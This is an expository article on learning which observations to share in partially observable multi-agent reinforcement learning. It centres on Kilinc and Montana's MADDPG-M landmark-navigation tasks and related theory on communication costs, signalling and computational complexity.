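# Learning which observations to share in partially observable multi-agent reinforcement learning

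## Agents with private observations

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions lead to reward. Multi-agent reinforcement learning puts several agents in one environment, where each agent's actions change the situation the others face. Each agent typically observes only part of the environment, and some of its observations may be wrong. The agents could often do better by sharing observations, but then they also have to learn which ones are worth sharing.

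*Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Extremely Noisy Observations* (Kilinc and Montana, 2018) describes a task in which three agents on a flat field must together cover three landmarks without colliding. Every agent observes its own position and velocity and the true positions of the other two agents. Only one agent, called "gifted", observes the true positions of the landmarks. The other two receive false landmark positions, and none of the three knows which kind it has. Reward depends on distance to the true landmarks, so an agent that steers perfectly to a false one does badly. In the simplest version, the same agent is always gifted. In harder versions, the gifted agent changes between episodes (an episode is one run of the task, here 25 steps long) or even during one. When it changes between episodes, a flag in the observation marks the gifted agent, but the agents still have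 to learn what the flag means.

The task modifies "cooperative navigation", which Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*. In the original, every agent perceives all the landmarks correctly. Kilinc and Montana found that agents trained separately on it did about as well as agents trained with access to everyone's data, so communication had almost nothing to add. Communication becomes useful when agents perceive false landmark positions. Kilinc and Montana had in mind cooperative driving, where a car's sensors give an uncertain and occasionally wrong view of the road.

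### The game

The standard model for such a situation is the partially observable Markov game. Kilinc and Montana define it by eight components, which together form the tuple

$$G = (N, \mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{O}, \mathcal{Q}, \mathcal{T}, \mathcal{R}, \gamma).$$

Here $N$ is the number of agents and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of true states. In the example, a state includes the position of every agent and landmark. $\mathcal{A}$ contains the agents' action sets, $\mathcal{O}$ their possible observations and $\mathcal{Q}$ the functions that produce those observations. At each time step, the environment is in state $s$, and agent $i$ receives its private observation $o_i = \mathcal{Q}_i(s)$. The agent then chooses an action $a_i$, which in the landmark task consists of four numbers between 0 and 1, one for the speed in each direction. It receives a reward $r_i = \mathcal{R}(s, a_i)$,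 and the environment moves to the next state $s' = \mathcal{T}(s, a_1, \ldots, a_N)$, which depends on every agent's action. The word "Markov" means that the next state depends on nothing earlier than the current state and actions. The definition allows $\mathcal{Q}_i$ to leave out most of the state or represent it inaccurately.

Each agent tries to maximise the expected value of its own discounted return,

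$$R_i = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_i^t,$$

where $T$ is the last step and the discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.85$, the value in most of Kilinc and Montana's experiments, a reward five steps away counts for about 44% of an immediate one.

A closely related model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP), in which the whole team receives one joint reward at each step (Amato, 2024, *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*). *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) treats the two models as identical whenever all the agents have the same payoff. The landmark example is close to that special case because covering the landmarks earns the agents a collective reward. When agents have separate rewards, one may gain by keeping a good observation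 to itself, an incentive that a Dec-POMDP cannot represent.

Even the shared-reward case is very hard to solve exactly. When a single agent observes the full state, an algorithm can find the best policy in time polynomial in the size of the problem. Amato explains that finding the best policy for a finite-horizon Dec-POMDP is NEXP-complete, which in essence means that the running time grows doubly exponentially. So in practice the agents learn approximate solutions from experience.

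### How a single agent learns

It is easiest to start with one agent that perceives the true state. Its policy is the rule that turns what it perceives into an action. A deterministic policy, written $\mu_\theta(s)$, always gives the same action for the same input; $\theta$ stands for the adjustable weights of the neural network that computes it. The action-value function $Q^\mu(s,a)$ is the return the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows $\mu$ from then on. (This plain $Q$ has nothing to do with the observation functions $\mathcal{Q}$ above.) It satisfies the Bellman equation,

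$$Q^\mu(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma\, Q^\mu(s', \mu(s')) \,\right],$$

which says that an action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted worth of the situation it leads to.

An agent with a handful of possible actions can compare their $Q$ values and take the best, but it can't compare every action when actions are continuous. Dividing each action dimension into a few settings helps only when there are few dimensions, because the number of combinations grows exponentially. A robot arm with seven joints and three settings per joint has 2,187. *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (Lillicrap, Hunt et al., 2015) avoids this search by training two networks together. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates $Q^\mu$, which is used only to improve the actor. This algorithm, deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), is still in use, and *Reinforcement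 learning for control of partial differential equations* (2026) presents it as a practical choice for continuous control.

The critic learns by shrinking the squared gap between its prediction $Q(s,a)$ and a target

$$y = r + \gamma\, Q'(s', \mu'(s')).$$

A replay buffer and target networks keep training stable. The buffer stores past transitions $(s, a, r, s')$, and training draws random batches from it because consecutive steps are too similar to make good training data. The target networks, $Q'$ and $\mu'$, are copies of the critic and actor that change more slowly than the originals. Without them, the critic's training target would jump with every update of the critic's weights. In both Lowe and colleagues' and Kilinc and Montana's experiments, each update moves the copies one hundredth of the way towards the originals.

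The actor then follows the deterministic policy gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\, \nabla_\theta\, \mu_\theta(s)\; \nabla_a Q^\mu(s,a)\big|_{a=\mu_\theta(s)} \,\right].$$

$J$ is the expected return and $\mathcal{D}$ the replay buffer. The second factor gives the direction in which a small change in the action would raise the critic's prediction. For example, if moving east slightly faster would raise the predicted return, it points east. The first factor gives the effect of each weight on the action, and the chain rule multiplies the two. During training, the agent also adds random noise to its actions, because otherwise it would never learn what other actions lead to. The formula requires continuous actions, which will also matter for communication, because a decision about sharing can be expressed as a number.

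### When the others are learning too

Replay assumes that a transition recorded long ago still describes how the environment responds. This assumption fails when several agents are learning at once. Suppose the gifted agent heads for the western landmark. Early in training, its teammates wander about and it arrives alone. Later, one of them has also learned to go west, and the two collide. The gifted agent may have had the same observation and taken the same action both times, but the outcome differed.

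This is non-stationarity. In symbols, with $\pi_j$ for the policy of agent $j$,

$$P(s' \mid s, a_i, \pi_1, \ldots, \pi_N) \neq P(s' \mid s, a_i, \pi'_1, \ldots, \pi'_N)$$

in general, once another agent's policy has changed. The environment's own rules may be perfectly constant. An agent's expected return can even shift while its own policy stays fixed, as *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) points out, and according to *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) the effect grows stronger the less the agents know about each other's policies. Single-agent methods treat the other agents as part of the scenery. Garrido-Merchán accepts this as exact when the others are frozen and rejects it for a training run in which everyone changes at once.

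A second problem is noise in the learning signal. An agent's reward depends on its teammates' actions, so a good action may be followed by a low reward. Lowe and colleagues analyzed a toy game in which $N$ agents have two actions each and earn a reward only if they coordinate. If the agents start by choosing at random, the probability that a single sample pushes their policies in the right direction is proportional to $0.5^N$.

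Their answer to both problems was multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient, or MADDPG. Each agent keeps an actor that runs on its own observation, $a_i = \mu_i(o_i)$, but its critic receives everyone's observations and everyone's actions:

$$\nabla_{\theta_i} J \approx \mathbb{E}_{o,a \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\, \nabla_{\theta_i}\, \mu_i(o_i)\; \nabla_{a_i} Q_i^\mu(o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_N, a_N)\big|_{a_i = \mu_i(o_i)} \,\right].$$

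The reasoning is that once all the actions are known, the policies behind them no longer matter for what happens next:

$$P(s' \mid s, a_1, \ldots, a_N, \pi_1, \ldots, \pi_N) = P(s' \mid s, a_1, \ldots, a_N).$$

Old transitions become usable again, and the critic can account for the collision in the west because its inputs include the teammate's action. Some drift remains because the return it has to predict also depends on how the agents act later, which keeps changing as they learn.

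The general scheme is called centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, typically in a simulator, the critics may use data from all the agents. Developers then discard the critics, and each agent runs on its actor alone. MADDPG trains a separate critic for each agent, so the agents can have different or even opposed rewards, but each critic's input grows with the number of agents. Amato reports that MADDPG is no longer widely used, though the centralised critic has spread through the field. Some work still builds on the algorithm, such as *Fully-Decentralized MADDPG with Networked Agents* (2025).

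### Why a better critic is not enough

During training, a critic with access to all the observations receives the gifted agent's true landmark positions along with the false ones, so it can learn to tell good moves from bad. This does not solve the landmark problem, because what the critic learns is hard to pass on to the actors.

*On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Baisero and colleagues, 2024) gives a very small example, the Guess Game. Two agents each observe a random bit and then choose a bit. They earn 10 if both choices match the *other* agent's observation, −10 if neither does, and 0 otherwise. A centralised critic can distinguish these outcomes perfectly, but this doesn't help because neither agent can observe the bit it needs to match, so every possible policy averages zero. If the agents could swap observations before choosing, they would score 10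 every time.

The same paper proves something more general. Let $h_i$ be agent $i$'s history of observations and actions, and $\mathbf{h}$ and $\mathbf{a}$ the histories and actions of the whole team. The value that a critic limited to agent $i$'s own data learns is then an average of the centralised values:

$$Q_i(h_i, a_i) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) \mid h_i, a_i \,\right].$$

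An actor that receives only $h_i$ must use the same action distribution for every situation its teammates might be in, so its updates average over those situations with either critic. In expectation, centralised and decentralised critics therefore yield the same policy gradient. The proof covers shared-reward games and assumes that the critics have converged to accurate values and that the policies are stochastic and trained on-policy. It does not strictly cover MADDPG, which uses deterministic actors and a replay buffer. A centralised critic may also be easier to train in practice. Even without the proof's assumptions, no training signal can make a policy respond to information it never receives, as the Guess Game shows.

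When an agent receives false positions, the same observation can occur over many episodes with the true landmarks in very different places. The critic can provide a correction for each episode, but these corrections point in every direction, so the agent's best compromise is to stay near the centre. Kilinc and Montana observed this with both DDPG and MADDPG, where the agents simply moved towards the middle. Even the gifted agent failed to learn sensible behaviour, because its teammates' arbitrary movements made its reward too noisy.

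In one of Lowe and colleagues' tasks, a speaker sees which of three landmarks is the target, and a listener must go to that landmark but can't tell which one it is. The speaker can send the listener a symbol at every step. The MADDPG listener reached the target 84.0% of the time, against 32.0% for DDPG. The centralised critic helped the pair learn to use a channel that the designers had provided, which MADDPG agents in the separate landmark task don't have.

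Agents can also get some information by watching each other move, though this is a weak substitute for sharing observations. In keep-away, another of Lowe and colleagues' tasks, adversaries have to infer the target from the movements of agents that know it. A misinformed agent could in principle follow the accurately informed one in the same way, if it had worked out which one that was, but it would then arrive at a landmark that already has an agent on it. Memory would not help much either, because a long run of false positions is hardly more useful than a single one. Amato is nevertheless right to object that MADDPG's policies react only to the latest observation, and that policies under partial observability should in general use the whole history.

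The agents therefore have to share the observations themselves. The simplest method is for every agent to send its observations to every other agent, which takes $N(N-1)$ transmissions per step, according to Kilinc and Montana (2019) in seminar slides that share their paper's title. With three agents this is only six transmissions, but the number grows quickly with $N$. Each of the three policies also has three sets of landmark positions, two of them false, and has to learn which set is correct.

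The alternative is to share selectively, which raises the question of whether agents can learn from task reward alone when to share a private observation. Kilinc and Montana's algorithm, MADDPG-M (the last M stands for "medium"), gives each agent two policies. The communication policy $\nu_i$ maps the private observation to a communication action $c_i = \nu_i(o_i)$, in the simplest case a number from 0 to 1 that represents the agent's willingness to share. The agents' communication actions together determine the contents of the medium, which stores the observation $m_i$ currently shared with each agent $i$. The action policy then chooses a movement based on the private and shared observations, $a_i = \mu_i(o_i, m_i)$. During training the agents move at every step, but each sharing decision lasts for $C$ steps, and the communication policy learns from the task reward summed over those steps.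 The action policy learns from a separate reward that depends on what the medium contains. The environment doesn't reward sharing itself, so a low sum may mean that the wrong agent shared its observation, or that the right one did and its teammates moved badly. The main difficulty of the approach is telling these two cases apart, which is a credit assignment problem.

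## What it is worth to share an observation

Before agents can learn when to share, there has to be some measure of whether sharing helped. The natural measure is the difference it makes to the team's expected return. Suppose agent $i$ observes $o_i$ while everyone's policies stay fixed. The value of sharing the observation is then

$$\Delta_i(o_i) = \mathbb{E}[R \mid o_i, \text{share}] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid o_i, \text{withhold}] - \kappa,$$

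where $R$ is the team's return and $\kappa$ is the cost of sending, if there is one. The agent should share when $\Delta_i$ is positive. Learning this quantity is awkward, because in any one situation the agent either shares or withholds and so experiences only one of the two returns. Both returns also depend on how the receivers act, which changes as they learn.

An agent can have three reasons to withhold an observation. First, the observation may be wrong, like the false landmark positions. Second, it may be correct but useless to the receiver. In the landmark task, for example, an agent doesn't need to report its own position because the others already observe it. Third, the drawbacks of sending it may outweigh the benefit. Goldman and Zilberstein, in *Optimizing Information Exchange in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, mention bandwidth use and the risk of revealing information to competing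 agents. MADDPG-M does not explicitly penalize sending, but its medium holds only one shared observation per receiver, so a useless observation can keep out a useful one.

### An illustration with two agents

The numbers in this example are invented. A target is on the left or the right with equal probability, and agents A and B each choose a side. Each correct choice adds 1 to the team's reward. A's observation shows the correct side 90% of the time, and B's does so 50% of the time. Sending an observation does not reduce the reward.

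| What the agents do | A's expected reward | B's expected reward | Team | Change from no sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither shares | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.4 | – |
| A shares, B follows A's observation | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 | +0.4 |
| B shares, A follows B's observation | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| B shares, A ignores it | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0 |
| Both share, each follows the other | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 0 |

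Sharing A's observation is worth 0.4 if B follows it, so sharing would still be worthwhile with any penalty below 0.4. Sharing B's observation either loses 0.4 or changes nothing, depending only on A's policy. The value of sharing an observation therefore comes entirely from what the receiver does with it.

If both agents share and each follows the other, the team earns 1.4, the same as if neither had shared. A's message raised the reward by 0.4 and B's lowered it by 0.4, but an agent that learns from the team's total reward can't detect either effect.

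An observation that is usually wrong can still be informative. If B observed the wrong side 90% of the time, A could choose the opposite of what B reported and be right 90% of the time. B's observation is useless when it is right 50% of the time, because it then has no relation to the target.

The values of several observations don't simply add up, either. Suppose A instead has three teammates who each observe the correct side 70% of the time, with independent errors. One of their observations is worth nothing to A, because A should trust its own whenever the two disagree. Two are still not enough to change its mind. But if all three contradict A, it does better to switch, and this raises its accuracy from 90% to 91%:

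$$0.1 \times 0.7^3 - 0.9 \times 0.3^3 = 0.0343 - 0.0243 = 0.01.$$

The third message is thus worth something only if the other two also arrive.

### Can extra information hurt?

There is a simple argument that sharing an observation can't make the outcome worse. A receiver can always ignore a useless observation, as A does in the fourth row of the table.

Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, proved a version of this for teams with a shared reward. Suppose a team with any communication policy, even one of silence or lying, receives reward $K$ on average. If every agent instead sends its full observation at every step, each agent can work out which messages its teammates would have sent under the old policy. It can then act as it would have under that policy, so the team can still receive $K$. With the best action policies for full sharing, the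 team receives at least $K$, so no selective policy can do better than full sharing.

The proof assumes that messages are free and arrive instantly and without errors, and that the agents remember everything and share a correct model of the environment. It also assumes that the action policies are optimal for the information they receive. This last assumption fails during learning, because an agent hasn't yet learned what to ignore.

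In the two-agent example, suppose A at first follows B's message half the time. The team then earns 1.2 on average, less than the 1.4 it would earn without messages, and the loss continues until A learns to ignore B. The opposite problem arises with A's good observation. If B starts out ignoring messages, A gains nothing by sharing, so training does not push its communication policy towards sharing. But if A stops sharing, B never learns that A's messages are worth following. The agents therefore have to learn what to share and which messages to follow at the same time.

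Kilinc and Montana claim that giving every agent all the observations does not help when most of them are noise. This is much more plausible as a claim about what agents manage to learn than as a claim about the best possible policy, where it is too strong. If the second agent is always the gifted one, a policy that receives everything can use that agent's landmark positions and ignore the rest. The claim about learning needs experiments, and Kilinc and Montana did compare MADDPG-M with agents that receive all the observations. A later section describes those tests.

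### Paying to communicate

When sending messages carries a penalty, even ideal agents should sometimes stay silent. Researchers studied this trade-off well before deep reinforcement learning. *Communication in Multi-agent Markov Decision Processes* (Xuan, Lesser and Zilberstein, 2000) added a communication stage before every action, in which each agent decides whether exchanging information is worth the penalty.

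In their example, two robots start in opposite corners of a four-by-four grid and try to meet before a deadline. Each knows its own position but incurs a penalty for learning the other's, and each move goes in the intended direction only with probability $q$. Finding the best policy was infeasible even in this small problem, because it depends on the whole history of positions and messages, so Xuan and colleagues compared two simple rules. Under "no news is good news", the robots head for an agreed meeting point and communicate only if one of them fails to make the planned progress, in which case they choose a new point. Under "silent commitment", they keep the original meeting point and never communicate.

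Communicating did better than silent commitment when there was no penalty for it, but lost this advantage as the penalty rose. The advantage disappeared at a lower penalty with reliable movement ($q = 0.96$) than with unreliable movement ($q = 0.80$), because there was less uncertainty for a message to remove. When the deadline was very tight, silent commitment did slightly better, because a robot that learned of a problem had no time to carry out another plan.

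Xuan and colleagues published a version of this model in 2001. According to Pynadath and Tambe, it allowed for any communication cost but covered only some of the problems in which the agents' observations together determine the state. *Rational Communication in Multi-Agent Environments* (Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee, 2001) treated self-interested agents, which choose their messages for their own benefit.

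Pynadath and Tambe then built a more general model in which observations can also be noisy and leave part of the state hidden from the whole team. They applied it to an agent that is the first to learn that the team has reached its goal and must decide whether to tell the others, who might otherwise keep working unnecessarily. Holding the rest of the communication policy fixed, their criterion compares the team's expected reward when the agent sends the message at that moment and when it never sends it. This is the $\Delta_i$ defined above, applied to one message.

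Agents in an earlier system called STEAM sent the message if the probability of a badly coordinated finish, multiplied by the penalty for one, was greater than the penalty for communicating. If that probability were 20% and the penalty for a badly coordinated finish were 10, they would send the message whenever the penalty for communicating was below 2. Pynadath and Tambe found that this shortcut tended to make agents send too many messages across a significant range of problems. Their exact criterion avoids that but takes far more computation, because it adds up rewards over every possible sequence of states and observations. With ten states, ten joint observations and five steps, there are up to $(10 \times 10)^5$ sequences, or ten billion, for a single decision.

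They also worked out how communication changes the difficulty of finding the best policies for a team. Without communication, or with costly communication, the problem is in general NEXP-complete, like the Dec-POMDP of the previous section. Free communication makes it PSPACE-complete, which is as hard as planning for a single agent that observes only part of the state. If communication is free and the agents' combined observations determine the state, the problem can be solved in polynomial time. A simplified landmark task with finitely many positions and a permanently gifted agent would belong to this easiest group, because that agent's observation completes everyone else's. The task is hard for Kilinc and Montana's agents because they have to learn from reward who is gifted and what to do about it.

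### A model with a separate communication step

Liu, You and Zhang (2026), in *Principled Learning-to-Communicate with Quasi-Classical Information Structures*, connect this older theory with the newer work on learned communication. In their model, agents with a common reward go through two stages at every time step $h$. Each agent first receives its observation and picks a communication action, which selects the parts of its private information to send to all the others. The team pays a communication cost $\kappa_h$ for what they send. Each agent then picks a control action using everything it now knows, and the team receives the reward $r_h$. Over an episode of $H$ steps, the agents try to maximise

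$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H} (r_h - \kappa_h)\right].$$

The agents may also share some baseline information automatically and without penalty. For example, each agent might learn everything its teammates observed and did one step earlier. A communication action then determines only what an agent sends beyond this baseline.

### Why private information makes the decision hard

Liu and colleagues prove that finding the best strategy for the team becomes NP-hard, in general, when an agent can look at its observation before deciding whether to share it. NP-hard problems are at least as hard as many well-known scheduling and routing problems, and no known algorithm solves them in polynomial time.

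The proof uses the team decision problem, which Tsitsiklis and Athans proved NP-hard in 1985. In this problem, two agents each receive a private number and choose between two options without consulting each other. The cost depends on both numbers and both choices, and the task is to find the pair of decision rules with the lowest average cost. Liu and colleagues encode it as a communication problem with only two agents and three steps. The agents can always obtain the full reward, so only the cost of communicating is left to optimise. At the last step, each agent must send one of its two earlier observations, and the cost depends on which observations they send and on the private numbers they have just observed. Any method for finding the best communication strategy would therefore also solve the team decision problem.

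Decisions based on private information are difficult partly because they can also convey information, which is called signalling. In the left-right example, suppose each message costs 0.1 and B knows that A sends one only when it observes the target on the left. If no message comes, B can conclude that A observed the target on the right. B therefore always learns A's observation, even though A sends a message only half the time, and the team earns $1.8 - 0.05 = 1.75$ on average. If A sent its observation every time, the team would earn 1.70. The robots that treated no news as good news also used signalling. Signalling can save messages, but what the receiver can infer from silence depends on the sender's whole strategy, so the agents can't work out the sender's best rule and the receiver's separately.

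Liu and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring each agent to decide what to share using only common information, meaning what all the agents already know. An agent can still send private information, but it can't use that information to decide whether to send it. In the example, A would have to send either every time or never, so the team could get at most 1.70, which is 0.05 less than it could without the restriction. The restriction lets the agents choose their communication actions together by comparing a list of possibilities, instead of working out a separate rule for every private observation.

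The communication policies in MADDPG-M are unrestricted, because $c_i = \nu_i(o_i)$ depends only on the agent's private observation. This is hard to avoid when the gifted agent changes between episodes, because the flag that marks it is part of its private observation, and it needs that flag to decide whether to share. Under the restriction, it could use the flag only if the other agents had already learned about it through some baseline sharing.

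The hardness result is about worst cases, so it doesn't mean that MADDPG-M must fail. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can find the best sharing strategy for every problem of this type, and MADDPG-M isn't guaranteed to find it. But the result doesn't show that the landmark tasks are hard to solve exactly, or that agents can't learn a good but suboptimal strategy. The problem in the proof also gets its difficulty from an elaborate communication cost, which MADDPG-M's tasks don't have.

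Even with the restriction, Liu and colleagues find other ways for the problem to become hard:

- **Agents may not know enough about the decisions that affect them.** The algorithms need what control theorists call a "quasi-classical" information structure. This means that if one agent's decision affects another, the second agent knows what the first knew when it decided. Without it, even a nearly optimal strategy is PSPACE-hard to find. Communication could in principle fill the gap, but if it costs too much, the agents won't use it.
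- **Agents may share actions that do nothing.** An agent can use an action with no effect on the environment as a code for its private information and then share the action. This brings signalling back, and the problem is NP-hard again.
- **Teammates may be unable to detect changes in the state.** If one agent's actions change the state in ways that the others' observations don't reflect, the problem is again PSPACE-hard.

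### What the algorithms achieve

For problems that have none of these difficulties, Liu and colleagues give algorithms with guarantees. They first split every time step in two, so that communicating and acting become separate moves in a Dec-POMDP that is twice as long. They then add certain past actions to the common information, so that what it implies about the state no longer depends on which strategies the agents followed. Otherwise, a planner would have to consider every strategy the agents might have used. Finally, the algorithms compress the common information, typically by keeping only the most recent part, and work backwards from the last step to the first.

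If the agents know how the environment works, the planning algorithm gets within any fixed margin of the best strategy that obeys the restriction. It does so in quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential, as $n^{\log n}$ does. If the agents don't know how the environment works, a learning algorithm does the same with high probability, using a quasi-polynomial number of samples. The guarantees cover eight patterns of baseline sharing, most of which need further conditions on the environment, such as a reward that splits into one part per agent. The guarantees also require the agents' joint observations to be reasonably informative about the state.

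Liu and colleagues tested their approach on two small standard problems. In Dectiger, two agents have to work out from noisy sounds which of two doors hides a tiger. In Grid3x3, two robots try to meet on a three-by-three grid. In both, the agents automatically receive each other's information one step late, so extra communication only lets them have it sooner. Liu and colleagues trained the agents with 20 random seeds and charged 0.1, 0.05 or 0.01 for each item sent. They also tried no extra sharing at all, and free sharing of everything. These are the average scores after communication costs:

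| Problem and number of steps | No extra sharing | Cost 0.1 | Cost 0.05 | Cost 0.01 | Free full sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dectiger, 4 | 1.32 | 1.33 | 1.44 | 1.54 | 1.57 |
| Dectiger, 10 | 3.31 | 3.37 | 3.51 | 3.69 | 3.87 |
| Grid3x3, 4 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| Grid3x3, 6 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Grid3x3, 8 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Grid3x3, 10 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 1.03 | 0.15 |

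As the theory predicts, Dectiger scores higher when the communication cost is lower. On the grid, agents that faced a cost of 0.1 had the same average score before and after subtracting communication costs, so they had evidently almost stopped communicating. Lower costs led them to communicate more and score higher.

Free full sharing, in the last column, gives the best result on the grid at four steps but does worse than no extra sharing at eight and ten steps. Its ten-step score varies a lot (0.15 ± 0.19) but is still far below the 0.73 for no extra sharing. By Pynadath and Tambe's theorem, the best team with free full sharing can't do worse than the best team without it, so the agents must have learned poor strategies for using the information. Liu and colleagues do not explain why, but full sharing gives the algorithm more common information to compress, which might be part of the reason.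 At ten steps, the agents with a sharing cost of 0.01 per item earned 1.25 before costs, more than eight times as much as the agents that received everything for free.

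## How a communication policy chooses the observation to share

In MADDPG-M, each agent receives only one shared observation at a time, regardless of team size. The medium chooses this observation by comparing the communication actions $c_i$ produced by the agents' communication policies. It stores the observation chosen for agent $i$ as $m_i$, which that agent's action policy uses alongside its own observation.

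In the simpler version, called broadcasting, $c_i$ is a single number from 0 to 1. Every agent receives the observation of the agent with the highest number:

$$m_i = o_k \quad \text{for every } i, \quad \text{where } k = \arg\max_j c_j.$$

If the three agents' numbers are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.4, agent 2's observation fills all three slots, including agent 2's own, so agent 2 receives a copy of the observation it already has.

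The medium passes on the sender's whole raw observation, including the sender's own position $p_k$. Receivers need this position to locate landmarks because each agent observes them relative to itself. A landmark at $\ell_k$ relative to the sender is at $p_k + \ell_k - p_i$ relative to receiver $i$, and the action policy has to learn this conversion from experience. The action policy does not receive the sender's willingness, so it can't treat an observation selected with a willingness of 0.95 differently from one selected with a willingness of 0.05.

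### Sending different observations to different agents

A broadcast is enough when one gifted agent observes all the landmarks correctly. In a second group of tasks, Kilinc and Montana assign each landmark to an agent. Each agent observes only one landmark correctly, and it may be a teammate's. For example, agent 1 might observe agent 2's landmark, agent 2 agent 3's, and agent 3 agent 1's. A single broadcast could then give only one agent the position it needs.

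For these tasks they use unicasting, in which each agent outputs one number per possible receiver. Agent $j$'s willingness to share with agent $i$ is $c_{j,i}$, and

$$m_i = o_k, \quad \text{where } k = \arg\max_j c_{j,i}.$$

Suppose the agents output these numbers:

| | To agent 1 | To agent 2 | To agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1's willingness | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Agent 2's willingness | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
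| Agent 3's willingness | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| **Observation received** | Agent 3's | Agent 1's | Agent 2's |

The highest number in each column determines whose observation that column's agent receives. Agent 1 receives agent 3's observation because 0.8 is the highest number in the first column. By the same rule, agent 2 receives agent 1's observation and agent 3 receives agent 2's. Every agent in the example above now has the position of its own landmark.

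One agent can win several columns, and if it wins all of them, the result is a broadcast. An agent that wins its own column receives nothing new. With three agents, unicasting therefore allows $3^3 = 27$ arrangements, compared with three for broadcasting. If only one arrangement is right, agents that choose their numbers at random will find it a third of the time when broadcasting but less than 4% of the time when unicasting.

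### Willingness is only relative

Only the order of the willingness values matters, so 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 lead to the same broadcast as 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01. The agents therefore can't signal that all their observations are bad, and when broadcasting they can't choose to share nothing. If all three agents observed false landmarks, one agent's false observations would still be broadcast. This does no harm in Kilinc and Montana's tasks, where there is always a correct observation to share, but it could in other tasks.

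One remedy is to let agents stay silent. In *Wireless Communication Enhanced Value Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each agent decides at every step whether to transmit. Three agents hunting prey on a ten-by-ten grid learned to transmit about 65% of the time and performed about as well as agents that always communicated.

Another remedy is an absolute measure of reliability. *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) trains language-model agents to attach to each answer a probability $c$ that it is correct. The next agent receives both and can use the probability to decide whether to check the answer. Part of the training reward is $1 - (Y - c)^2$, where $Y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. An agent that is right 70% of the time maximizes the average of this term by reporting 0.7. Computing the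 reward requires labels for which answers are correct. Kilinc and Montana's agents get no such labels for their observations, so nothing in their training makes willingness behave like a probability.

Each slot is also limited to one observation, and Kilinc and Montana acknowledge that some tasks may require several at once. In the previous section's example of an agent with three moderately reliable teammates, one message was worthless but all three together had some value, so a medium with one slot per agent couldn't help.

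### Who compares the numbers?

An agent can compute its own willingness, but it can't tell from its own observation whether a teammate's is higher. In a simulation, the program compares the numbers. Real vehicles would need a central coordinator or a protocol for comparing them among themselves. Kilinc and Montana describe MADDPG-M's execution as decentralised, which is true of the policies but not of this comparison.

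SchedNet, a very similar method, was introduced in *Learning to Schedule Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Moon and colleagues, 2019). Each agent computes a weight $w$ from its own observation, and the $k$ agents with the highest weights broadcast short learned messages instead of raw observations. To select these agents without a central scheduler, Kim and colleagues adapted a technique from Wi-Fi in which each agent waits for a time of $1 - w$ and then transmits if the channel is free. Agents with weights of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 would wait 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8, so the agent with the highest weight would transmit first. In a network simulation, this selected the right agents 98% of the time, and the team achieved 98.9% of its performance under perfect selection. The same timers would suit broadcasting in MADDPG-M, but unicasting would need a separate set of timers for each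 receiver.

The receiver could also choose the sender, which avoids the comparison. In *HiComm* (Zhao, Jha and colleagues, 2026), an agent picks a topic and then a teammate to ask about it, and the teammate returns one matching piece of its raw observation. Zhao and colleagues tested this on a simulated cyberattack in which each attacker operates in its own part of a network. With a centralised critic, the team scored 1,941 using *HiComm*, 990 without communication and 2,110 when every agent received everything.

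A HiComm agent picks the teammate using only its own observation, so it needs to know who is likely to be well informed. That is easier when each attacker has a known place in the network. In the landmark task where a flag marks the gifted agent, the other two agents can tell that they are not gifted but not which teammate is, so at the start of an episode they could only guess. A sender-driven rule works better here because the gifted agent can tell from its flag that it is gifted.

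### How an agent can judge its own observation

The communication policy receives only the agent's latest private observation. It has no memory and can't compare the observation with other agents' observations. How it can distinguish a good observation from a bad one depends on the task.

When the same agent is always gifted, observations don't need to indicate which agent it is. Each agent has its own communication policy, so the gifted agent's policy can learn to output a high number whatever it observes, while the others learn to output low ones. The networks' weights then encode which agent is gifted, so if another agent became gifted after training, the team would go on sharing the wrong observation.

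When the gifted agent changes between episodes, the policy can use the flag. In the hardest version, the gifted agent is whichever one is closest to the centre of the field, which can change during an episode. Kilinc and Montana explain that the agents have to work out who is closest from their relative positions. In principle, if each agent's willingness falls as its own distance from the centre grows, the maximum will select the closest agent without any agent comparing distances. But the three policies are separate networks, so they must learn compatible scales. If agent 1's numbers ranged from 0.5 to 1 and agent 2's from 0 to 0.5, agent 2 would never be selected.

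The method works only if something indicates which observation to share. If the gifted agent changed at random between episodes, there were no flag, and true and false positions looked alike, no communication policy could select the right observation more than a third of the time on average.

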